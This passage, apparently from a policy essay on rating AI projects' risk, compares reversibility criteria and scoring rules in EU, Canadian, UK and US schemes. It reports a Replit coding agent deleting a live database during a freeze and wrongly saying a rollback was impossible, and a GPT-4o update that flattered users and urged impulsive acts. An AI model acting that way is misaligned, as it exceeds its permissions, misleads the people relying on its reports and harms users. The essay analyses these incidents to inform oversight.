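*Article 7* of the EU's AI Act makes reversibility one of the legal criteria the European Commission must consider when it judges whether a use of AI is risky enough to add to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available. It may not regard an outcome as easily reversible if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights. Canada's government asks a similar question about the reversibility of automated decisions.

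The criterion applies to the outcome, so a company cannot satisfy it just by showing that it can roll back its software. A related criterion counts effective redress under existing EU law in a use's favour, but excludes claims for damages. This fits the distinction between undoing harm and compensating for it.

The rule is blunt, though, because if the claims sorter discriminates against a group, even a one-day delay counts as not easily reversible, just as an eviction does. The Commission can account for the difference through other criteria, which cover the intensity of the harm and the number of people affected. But it can add a use to the list only if that use threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the rule covers exactly those harms. Reversibility can therefore hardly ever count in favour of a use that the Commission has reason to worry about. This is a sensible presumption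 for a regulator, since many companies will claim that they can fix things later, but an organisation ranking its own projects needs a finer scale.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday its staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and about two more to fix it.

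This was quick by the standards of most organisations, and the deployed system proved fully reversible. But restoring the old version did not undo any serious decisions people had already made because of the model's encouragement, such as leaving a job or a marriage. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 100,000 of them made such a decision, that would be 5,000 people. The true number is unknown and could be much lower, since many people ignore a chatbot's advice, and some of those who followed it would have done the same thing anyway.

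The case also shows that a fault can please the people best placed to report it, making them less likely to do so. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' approval. Users are much worse at reporting errors they enjoy than errors that annoy them, so a team that relies on complaints should expect to take a long time to detect the errors users enjoy.

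### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an AI coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes (Fortune, 2025). The deletion was not hard to detect, but the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he at first believed it.

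The agent was wrong, and the deletion was reversible. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and according to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that the database had been restored from a backup. The Stack noted that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. A user who believed the agent might have spent months rebuilding the records by hand. A remedy is of little use to someone who doesn't know about it, and the system that caused the damage is an unreliable source of that information. Lemkin told Fortune that, given what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

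Remedies also expire. Replit's *Data recovery* guide lists up to seven days of history for a live database on the Core plan, and up to 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. That is ample for a deleted database, which people notice at once, but much less useful if an agent changes some of the phone numbers in a customer list and nobody calls those customers for a month. Even within the limit, restoring an earlier copy discards the good work people have done since, and that loss grows each day. According to the guide, restoring the database does not restore the app's code, so the customer has to bring both back to the same moment.

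Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This protects live data better than a faster rollback would, because if an agent deletes a development database, nobody urgently needs to restore it.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government used an automated method, known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. It spread each person's income from tax records evenly over fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. The arithmetic was simple, but it gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they were out of work and entitled to claim. Unless people could explain the discrepancy,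 the government told them that they owed it money.

The government had no proper legal basis for these debts. It demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

The government was fairly successful at returning the money. It promised to cancel the debts, and by the time of a first settlement it had refunded A$707.9 million, about 94% of what it had taken. That settlement added A$112 million, mostly for interest. An official who asked in 2015 whether the scheme's mistakes could be reversed could have truthfully answered that the government could always pay people back.

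People had taken out loans and drawn down their pensions to find the money, according to the public inquiry that Information Age quotes, and this was much harder to reverse. In the objections they sent to the court in 2021, many described their shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and a mother said that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment that approved a second settlement, refers to many documented deaths connected with the debts. The judge called the suffering ongoing and wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

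The second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, and its terms separate compensation from restoration. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) excludes the debt itself, and interest on it, from the financial losses that people can claim, because earlier payments had already dealt with those. The scheme instead pays for further losses that the debt caused, with up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm that followed from a financial loss, and up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness.

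Compensation has been slow and incomplete. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered for a share, which is fewer than a third of those who received unlawful demands. A government can send refunds automatically, but compensation of this kind reaches only people who hear about it and apply, and the larger sums require evidence of what they went through. Administering the settlement may cost up to A$60 million. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia expects the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, about thirteen years after Robodebt began.

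Robodebt also complicates the idea of detection time, because people noticed the fault early. Government lawyers raised concerns in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected it as a basis for debts. In Beach's view the illegality was clear by 2017 at the latest, yet the scheme ran for another two and a half years. At its average rate of collection, it would have collected about A$430 million of the A$751 million in that time. In the formula, *d* should therefore run until somebody with the power to stop the system accepts that it is wrong, even if a complaint has already reached a junior officer or a single tribunal.

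The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route for people to have automated decisions reviewed, and that staff should not pursue a debt while somebody disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to. If collection is paused, a letter of apology can still largely correct an error. The benefits office could similarly keep its errors correctable by making part payments to everyone in the fraud queue. It would lose some money to real fraudsters, but it can absorb that loss, and a claimant who gets half the rent on time is much less likely to lose their home.

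### Published model weights

In each of these cases somebody could at least stop the system. That is no longer possible once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the company. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and then published the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

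Suppose a company offers a new model only as a hosted service, which runs on the company's own computers, and publishes the weights twelve days later. During those twelve days it can change or withdraw the model for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Afterwards it can still correct its own service and publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. Forkast pointed out that people could run Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights on machines with no outside connection, where nobody can monitor them, and could quickly remove the model's safeguards. Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. Such a licence may deter a business that fears a lawsuit, but it is unlikely to deter a criminal.

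A hosted period is useful only for faults that appear during it. Twelve days would be enough to catch a fault like GPT-4o's, which took three days to notice when hundreds of millions of people were using the model. It would probably not be enough to reveal a fault like the claims sorter's skew, which shows up only when somebody compares totals over months.

Publishing weights is therefore about as irreversible as a decision about software can be. By Sunstein's test, it is objectionable only if the change is also for the worse and large enough to matter. A small model that only corrects spelling does no harm by being available forever. Permanence can even be a benefit, because a hospital that has checked one version of a model can keep using it, whatever the developer later decides.

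The yearly harm from a permanently available model may also fall over time. In the formula, the day of repair never comes, so the total harm depends on whether *h* falls. Suppose misuse of a model does £1 million of harm in its first year, and the harm then halves each year as defences improve and newer models replace it. The total never exceeds £2 million, whereas it would grow without limit if the yearly harm stayed level. Nobody can be sure in advance which pattern a given model will resemble, and for a capable model even the first year could be very bad.

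How a company releases its models also affects how it should rate the test writer. If the test writer misses a dangerous trait in a hosted model, the company can stop further damage by withdrawing the model once someone discovers the trait. If the company has already published the weights, the trait remains in every copy. The company should therefore reassess the test writer before it first publishes the weights of a model the test writer has examined, even if the test writer's code has not changed.

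## Combining the criteria into one tier

After a team has rated a project's severity, its reversibility and perhaps its likelihood of failure, it needs to combine the ratings into one tier. The choice of rule for combining them can move a project from the lowest tier to the highest, even when its ratings stay the same.

### Four rules for one project

The simplest rule is to add up points across all the criteria and set cutoffs on the total. Another rule is to multiply likelihood by severity, which gives a rough estimate of expected harm. An organisation can also base the tier on the worst single rating. Or it can use any of these rules for most projects but let one criterion, or a combination of two, override the result.

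When an organisation adds points, a good rating on one criterion can make up for a bad one on another. The worst-rating and override rules prevent this. *AI Exposure and AI Resilience* (2026), a scheme for rating software companies, calls scoring with such rules "non-compensatory".

Suppose the benefits office wants an AI system, the records cleaner, to find duplicate claimant files and delete the extra copies. In its worst realistic failure, it deletes 300 files that it mistook for duplicates. Some of them hold the only copy of a medical letter, and those claimants go without disability payments for months while they try to prove their case again. The office keeps backups for 30 days, but a year may pass before anyone opens a dormant file.

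The office rates the project from 1 to 4 on four criteria. Severity gets a 3. Irreversibility also gets a 3, because hospitals could replace some of the letters but not all. Likelihood gets a 1 because the system made no such mistake in testing, and complexity gets a 1 because staff can easily explain how it matches files. Tier 4 is the highest of the four tiers, and the cutoffs for any score are 25%, 50% and 75% of its maximum.

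| Rule | Result for the records cleaner | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply likelihood by severity | 1 × 3 = 3 out of 16, or 19% | 1 |
| Add points | 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 out of 16, or 50% | 2 |
| Worst single rating | 3 | 3 |
| Override if severity and irreversibility are both at least 3 | Override applies | 4 |

Much of the disagreement comes from the low likelihood rating. Multiplying even the highest severity by a likelihood of 1 gives only 4 out of 16, so with these cutoffs a project with that likelihood always falls in the lowest tier, regardless of its severity.

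The total depends heavily on which criteria the office included. Complexity doesn't affect how badly a lost medical letter hurts a claimant, but its low rating pulls the total down. Without that criterion, the project would score 7 out of 12, or 58%, and move up to Tier 3. A long questionnaire can reduce the weight of a serious danger by covering many other things.

The rules also differ in which improvements lower a project's tier. Suppose the office adds two years of backups to the project's description, which reduces irreversibility to 1. The total falls to 6 out of 16, which is still Tier 2, and the product and the worst rating stay the same. The override rule is the only one that gives the project a lower tier, because the override no longer applies once the damage is easier to undo.

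### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's government combines the criteria by adding points. Federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a guide updated in May 2026, lists 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points in total.

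| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

A project that scores up to 25% of the points is at Level 1, "little to no impact". Level 2 goes up to 50%, Level 3 goes up to 75%, and anything higher is Level 4, "very high impact".

The level affects what a department has to do. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires expert review and public notice for a Level 2 system but not for a Level 1 system. From Level 3, a human must make the final decision and the department's most senior official must approve the system. A Level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board itself, a committee of ministers.

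According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, officials set the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. They gave data slightly more weight than impact. A project with the worst possible answer to all 20 impact questions would get 52 points from them, or 31%, enough only for Level 2. To reach Level 4, it would also need about two-thirds of the points available in the other areas.

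Some of the data questions are rough indicators of how likely a failure is, because a system that draws on several sources and connects to other systems has more ways to go wrong. But the sum of a likelihood indicator and a harm rating is hard to interpret. Expected harm multiplies the two, because a likely failure with no consequences does no damage.

Departments also answer 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points. A department that scores at least 62 of these points (80%) gets 15% off its project's risk score. A project with a risk score of 90, or 53%, is at Level 3. Raising its safeguard score from 61 to 62 would cut the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and remove the requirement that a human make the final decision. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises this way of combining risks and safeguards as unclear. The riskiest projects also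 get the largest deductions. A score of 160 falls by 24 points, while a score of 30 falls by 4.5.

Missing knowledge also lowers the score, because the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to pick the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know the answer to a question. A department knows least about its newest systems, so this instruction lowers their scores the most. The safety buffers that Caputo and colleagues propose would have the opposite effect, because they grow with uncertainty.

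The instruction is less harmful than it could be, because a department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when many answers are bound to be missing, and again before launch. The redesigned questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) also include "unsure" as an answer on whether the training data represent the people the system serves. But the reversibility question offers only "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible", so a department that doesn't know is supposed to choose "reversible".

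### The Employment Insurance model

Employment Insurance is Canada's unemployment benefit. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate what the claimant should have received. About 300,000 of these tasks come in each year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. The responsible department trained a model to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme could close the tasks in the last group and officers could work on the rest.

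Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the model a risk score of 30 and places it at Level 1. Data questions account for 18 of the 30 points, including four for using personal information and four for connecting to other IT systems. The department rated the effects of the decision as "reversible" and "brief", and chose "little to no impact" for each of five kinds of harm. Each of these seven answers added one point, the lowest score available.

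In the worst case the department describes, the model wrongly predicts "no change" for somebody who is entitled to a higher rate. In an earlier assessment of what appears to be the same model, Employment and Social Development Canada put the median loss in such cases at C$300 and the average at C$900. Those are modest sums on old claims, and the department can easily pay them once somebody notices the mistake.

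It is less clear that anybody would notice an underpayment. Officers check a random sample of the closed tasks and recalculate a claim if the claimant gets in touch, but a person who doesn't know about the missing money has no reason to do so. Suppose that 1% of the 300,000 yearly tasks were underpayments that the model wrongly closed. At C$900 each, 3,000 people would lose a total of C$2.7 million a year. The department could reverse every one of these errors, but only the ones it finds would count as "brief".

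The department justifies "reversible" and "brief" by saying that the model will reduce the backlog and free officers for more important cases. It uses the same paragraph, word for word, to justify its ratings on rights and equality. The paragraph describes the model's benefits but not how a claimant could get a wrongly closed task reopened. Level 1 makes this worse because it doesn't require a public notice, which might have prompted some claimants to ask.

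The model only just qualified for Level 1. The department used an older version of the questionnaire, and the maximum was apparently 126 points, the figure in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* guide. A score of 30 is then 24%. In its earlier assessment, the department had answered "yes" to a question on whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which was worth three points. This time it answered "no". Another "yes" would have brought the score to 33, or 26%, and the model to Level 2. (The earlier assessment did put the model at Level 2, with only 27 points, presumably because that version had a lower maximum.)

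### What an irreversible effect is worth

The Canadian guides give a maximum for each area but not for each question. The published assessments contain enough to work out the likely top score for reversibility. In the older version, the impact area was worth 42 points. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), from Canada's immigration department, show three "yes" answers in that area:

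- four points for a decision that requires judgement
- four for a system that one part of the organisation built and another part uses
- two for an operation that no human would otherwise perform.

That leaves 32 points for the eight remaining scored questions, which cover reversibility, duration, the degree of automation and the five kinds of harm. If all eight have the same maximum, each is worth up to four points. The scores for lower answers are consistent with this, since "reversible" earned one point and effects that mostly last some months earned two.

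An irreversible effect would therefore add three points more than a reversible one, while connecting to another IT system adds four. Three points is 2.4% of the old maximum of 126, or 1.8% of the current 169 if the weight is unchanged. Each level is about 25 percentage points wide, so whether a harm can be undone shifts the score by less than a tenth of a level.

Three points would just have moved the Employment Insurance model to Level 2, but only because it was so close to the cutoff. If the department had given the worst possible answer to all seven questions on reversibility, duration and harm, the score on these weights would have risen by 21 points to 51, or 40%, which is still Level 2. If it had also answered "yes" to public scrutiny and to very high stakes, the total would have been 58, or 46%. At Level 2, a system can make decisions without direct human involvement.

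This is hard to reconcile with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier guide, which distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" at the bottom to "irreversible and perpetual" at the top. A project could match the description of Level 4 but score at Level 2. The May 2026 guide lists reversibility and duration as two factors among several, which more accurately describes how the score is calculated. The redesign also added a question about how badly the system could affect people by wrongly including or overlooking them. Such an error is the worst case for the Employment Insurance model, so the new question should raise the scores of similar projects.

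Adding points limits the influence of any single answer, so one careless or dishonest answer usually doesn't change the level. Departments must also publish their results, and the two Employment Insurance assessments show the points for every answer, so outsiders can check the sums and dispute individual ratings. But limiting the influence of each answer also means that one very important answer may not change the level.

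Projects that do harm indirectly would score especially low. The test writer uses no personal data and has no clients, so it would get few points on a questionnaire like Canada's. It would not be scored at all under the earlier edition of the directive, which covers only systems that make or support decisions about clients.

### Multiplying likelihood by impact

In the UK Government's toolkit of September 2026, a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores to get a result from 1 to 25. The team also compares the risk with its department's risk appetite. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 5%, and a 5 means a chance above 80%. For financial impact, a 1 means a loss of less than £10,000, and a 5 means a loss of more than £1 million.

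For example, the appointment scheduler from the earlier comparison has a 90% chance of losing £50,000, which is on the border between impact 2 and impact 3, so it scores 10 (5 × 2) or 15 (5 × 3). The payment stopper has an estimated 0.2% chance of losing £5 million, so it scores 5 (1 × 5). The scores rank the two projects in the same order as their expected harms, which are £45,000 for the scheduler and £10,000 for the payment stopper.

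But suppose the payment stopper's true chance of failure is 4%. Its expected harm is then £200,000, more than four times the scheduler's. Its score stays at 5 because 4% is below 5%, so the scheduler still looks at least twice as risky. The scores therefore put the two in the wrong order, even for somebody who cares only about expected harm and knows the probabilities exactly.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described errors of this kind in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, and each cell has a priority. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs get the same priority although one risk is far greater than the other, and in some the smaller risk gets the higher priority. Cox also objected that two people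 can reasonably put the same hazard in different cells, because rating an uncertain consequence requires judgment.

Matrices do worst when severe failures are rare and mild ones are common. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", meaning that a manager would do better to choose at random. AI projects in an ordinary office may well follow this pattern, since managers tolerate frequent errors in a meeting summary but not in a system that stops payments.

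Multiplying the scores adds another distortion, because the numbers 1 to 5 are only labels for bands. In the UK table, the smallest loss in the top band is 100 times the largest loss in the bottom band, but it counts only five times as much. The table also has no scale for reversibility. Any delay of more than 24 hours in getting a service rates as Catastrophic, so a claimant's two-day wait and a year-long wait both score 5.

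Logarithmic scales, on which each band covers the same ratio, such as a factor of ten, would fix some of these faults. E. S. Levine argued for them in *Improving Risk Matrices* (2012). The UK toolkit's money bands are already close to logarithmic, with each threshold four or five times the last. But its lowest likelihood band covers everything from one in a billion to just under one in twenty. If 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10% were separate bands, the payment stopper's score would rise when its chance of failure went from 0.2% to 4%. Even with tenfold bands for both likelihood and severity, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by a factor of almost 100.

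In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), Nijs Jan Duijm accepted many of the criticisms of the matrix but tried to improve it rather than abandon it. He discussed how cell colours can express a deliberate aversion to major accidents, and suggested that a diagram with continuous scales could sometimes replace the grid.

The more practical defence is that without a matrix, most teams would talk the risk over and defer to the most senior person's impression rather than build a careful probability model. Even a crude grid makes them write down their assumptions. That seems a fair reason to use a matrix to start a discussion, but a much weaker one for letting the product of two scores decide the tier, particularly for a new system whose likelihood score is mostly guesswork.

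### Taking the worst rating

Liu and colleagues designed their ARC framework so that low ratings could not average out a high one. An assessor rates an AI agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of systems it can reach. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the top tier, and so does full autonomy.

One of their examples is a system that supports decisions, such as a tool that advises doctors. Its average rating is only 1.42, below their 1.5 boundary between the low and medium tiers. But it handles regulated data, which is rated 3, so it goes in the top tier.

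Liu and colleagues say they kept averaging to separate the low tier from the medium one, but in practice the average has no effect. An agent gets into the low tier only if every rating is 1, and a single 2 puts it in the medium tier. Apart from the autonomy level, the worst rating alone determines the tier. *POLAR* (2026), a method for screening the actions of AI agents, similarly gives a whole sequence of steps the score of its weakest step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero.

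A worst-rating rule puts many projects in the upper tiers. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues rate as examples, four are in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the lowest. An autocomplete tool for programmers, which does nothing until a person accepts its suggestion, is in the same middle tier as an agent that makes payments.

That payment agent also shows how much one rating can matter. It is described as executing purchases and payments, and the rubric reserves a 3 for "full transaction execution authority". Yet the example rates its authority to act as a 1, the rating for systems that only read or advise. Changing that 1 to a 3 would move the agent to the top tier. If the tier depended on the total score, the same correction would add two points out of a possible 36.

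Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their rule is too restrictive. They reply that no number of low ratings should offset a single high one, and that developers who learn early about a dangerous property can build protections against it. The first point is persuasive for a property such as control over a surgical robot, but less so for irreversibility alone. Nobody can unsend an email, so a strict assessor could give the notes tool a 3 for reversibility. The assessor would then demand outside validation and continuous monitoring, even though the tool's worst realistic failure would waste an afternoon.

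### A floor for severe and irreversible failures

A floor rule is a narrower kind of override that puts a project in the top tier, whatever its other ratings, if its worst realistic failure is both severe and irreversible. The organisation's ordinary rule sets the tier for every other project. The notes tool stays out of the top tier because its failures are mild, and a severe failure that staff could fully correct within an hour doesn't trigger the floor either.

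No number of extra points for irreversibility would have the same effect, because the danger lies in the combination of severity and irreversibility, and a sum scores them separately. To lift the Employment Insurance model from 24% to Level 4, an irreversible effect would have to be worth about 66 extra points out of 126. Any system that sent a letter nobody could take back would then get those 66 points too.

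The floor is also needed because every organisation will put some projects in too low a tier. The organisation can notice the mistake, repair the damage and raise the tier if the failures are reversible. But if a failure is severe and irreversible, the organisation learns that the tier was too low only from harm that a higher tier might have prevented.

Cox's analysis contains an objection to a floor rule, which gives top priority to severe and irreversible harm even in the lowest likelihood band. Cox proved that no cell in that band can have top priority if every top-priority cell is to represent more expected harm than every bottom-priority cell, because the probabilities in the band, and therefore the expected harm, can be arbitrarily close to zero. The proof is correct, but it has less force against a scheme based on the worst realistic failure, because the team has already dropped the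 paths that need several improbable events. The probabilities that remain in the lowest band are mostly guesses, any of which could be far too low.

The main drawback of a floor is over-classification, which means putting projects in a higher tier than they need. Suppose the top-tier review for one project costs £30,000 more than the ordinary review and prevents half of the worst failures, each of which would cost £5 million. The extra review pays for itself if the chance of such a failure is above 1.2%. If the chance is 0.2%, the organisation spends £30,000 to avoid an expected loss of £5,000. If it is 4%, the review avoids an expected loss of £100,000. A floor protects the organisation when it has misjudged that chance, but for many projects the extra spending will turn out to have been unnecessary.

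Over-classification also hurts the projects that need attention. An organisation with 300 days of expert time a year can give ten top-tier projects 30 days each, but it can give 60 projects only five. Five days may not be enough to find the skew in the claims sorter. This dilution of expert time is the best argument for requiring both conditions. If 30% of projects have a severe worst failure, 30% have an irreversible one and the two are independent, requiring either condition puts 51% of projects in the top tier, while requiring both puts 9% there. In practice the gap would be smaller, because severe harms are often irreversible.

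A floor also concentrates the arguments on two ratings. A team that wants a lighter review only has to persuade somebody that the damage is "mostly reversible", rather than improve its total. The organisation can make this harder by having somebody outside the team decide whether the condition is met, and by defining the condition in terms of facts, such as whether anyone affected could permanently lose a home, a job, their health or irreplaceable evidence.

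Under a strict floor, a long safe record cannot lower a project's tier, which would be wasteful for a method that a hundred offices had used safely for 20 years. As a compromise, such a project could stay in the top tier, with its approval and oversight, while its record replaced some of the testing. Often it is better to change the project. If the records cleaner moved suspected duplicates to an archive for two years instead of deleting them, the office could restore any genuine file that a claimant or an officer missed in that time. The floor would then no longer apply, and nobody would need to argue about how likely the mistake was.

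## What gets a tier: a use, a model or a single action

An organisation can give a tier to a use of AI, to the underlying model or to a single action by a system. Each choice misses some risks. Suppose the notes tool and the claims sorter run on the same commercial model. Rating the model would put both projects in the same tier, although the notes tool can waste an afternoon and the claims sorter can lead to somebody losing their home. Rating the uses would separate the two projects, but would not show that the same model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Rating single actions would make the claims sorter look low-risk, because each action is easy to reverse.

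### Uses: the European lists

The EU's AI Act mainly rates uses, and it bans some of them outright. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons, in which case the system counts as high-risk. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall explain in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) that the permitted uses are just as intrusive, but their purpose justifies the lower class. The same software can therefore be banned in one workplace and permitted as high-risk in another. Further bans take effect on 2 December 2026 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. They cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

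A system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. One way is to be a regulated product that has to pass an outside assessment, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of such a product. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people. The other way is for the system's purpose to be listed in Annex III, which covers fields such as hiring, policing and public benefits. The claims sorter's purpose would probably be on that list.

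The provider, usually the company or public body that developed the system, can exempt a listed system it judges to pose no significant risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people can't be exempted, so the claims sorter would probably not qualify. A provider that uses the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database before launch. The 2026 amendments kept both duties but cut two items from the registration form.

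Systems outside these groups face no mandatory requirements based on their risk level. The European Commission often draws the scheme as a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Gasiola, in *Rebuilding the pyramid*, argues that this picture is wrong in two places. "Limited risk" stands for transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and these apply alongside the risk levels. The pyramid also omits the exempted systems, which carry duties that minimal-risk systems don't. An organisation that copies the first error might classify a chatbot that decides benefit claims as "limited risk" because it is a chatbot, without checking whether it is also high-risk.

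The EU AI Act classes a system by its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This test is hard to apply to a general assistant with many possible uses. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an assistant counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show the assistant screening job applicants. A benefits office that repurposes an ordinary assistant to judge claims can itself take on a provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

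Most of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in service on the new date are largely exempt until somebody significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This creates an unfortunate incentive to launch early instead of testing for longer. A benefits office that launches a claims sorter in November 2027 could have more than two and a half years to comply, while one that spends two more months on testing must comply from the first day.

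### The American category

The US government's rules for its own uses of AI had two special categories under the Biden administration, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In April 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, replaced them with a single category, high-impact AI, in its memorandum M-25-21.

OMB treats a use of AI as high-impact when the output serves as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, somebody's civil rights, health or access to housing. It lists 15 groups of purposes that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI plays that role. They range from traffic control to medical diagnosis, and one includes detecting fraud against government services, which is part of what the claims sorter does. An agency official who thinks the presumption is wrong has to explain why in writing,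 and the agency must publish a summary.

The two schemes have different tests for removing a use from the list. In Europe the main issue is whether the system could do significant harm, while in the US it is how far the decision rests on the AI. Under OMB's rules, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so the officer's signature doesn't by itself remove the claims sorter. The benefits office would have to argue that its officers really decide on other grounds, and the rate at which they overrule the model would be good evidence for or against that claim.

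OMB also exempts pilots of limited scale and duration from the required safeguards if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and people can opt out where possible. A use can therefore face lighter rules as a small pilot than it does once more people depend on it.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place for their high-impact uses or stop them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Energy instead moved two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory out of the category, which freed them from the requirements. The two were Copilot Studio, a toolkit for building assistants, and Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant for office work. The new label may well be right for what the laboratory's staff do with them, though the timing looks convenient. "Copilot" is the name of a product, however, and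 no single label fits everything it can be used for. One employee might use it to word a lunch invitation and another to summarise the evidence in a disciplinary case.

### Certainty and fit

A fixed list offers certainty. A company can look up its category before it writes any code, an outsider can check the answer, and nobody has to guess a probability. Lists are also quick to use, which matters when the number of uses is growing fast. US agencies reported more than twice as many AI uses in 2025 as the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

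Tiering by use is a poor fit for projects whose danger doesn't come from their purpose, such as the records cleaner, which deletes duplicate claimant files. The AI Act's preamble gives the detection of duplicate applications as an example of a narrow procedural task, so the benefits office would have a fair case for an exemption even if its system were on the list. A careful lawyer would object that deleting a file goes well beyond detecting a duplicate, but someone checking purposes against a list has little reason to ask what the system does after it finds a match.

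Lists can be too strict as well. The European list puts software that decides who sees a job advert in the same entry as software that rejects candidates. The test writer would probably not be on that list, since testing other models isn't one of the listed purposes. The American list might cover it if a federal agency ran it, because it includes the testing of systems that would pose a significant safety risk if they failed. That entry is worth copying because one system's failure can lead to another's.

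Both schemes also leave much of the sorting to the people who want to run the system. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose a measurement method, or adjust what it measures, to get their systems into a lower class. They note that the Commission has never provided a method for calculating risk, although the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. They read the Act as implying a severity-first approach, which would leave less room for hacking because it relies less on guessed probabilities.

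### Models: thresholds of capability

A company about to release a general-purpose model doesn't know how it will be used, so a list of uses is little help. The company also can't look for one worst realistic failure, as a benefits office can, because that depends on what the system is connected to, and every customer connects the model to something different. Developers therefore ask what the model could do by itself or enable somebody to do, and they set thresholds at particular abilities.

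OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example. Its second version dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting it. Under the second version, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

- It is plausible, meaning that somebody can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
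- It is measurable, because tests of the capability closely track the potential for that harm.
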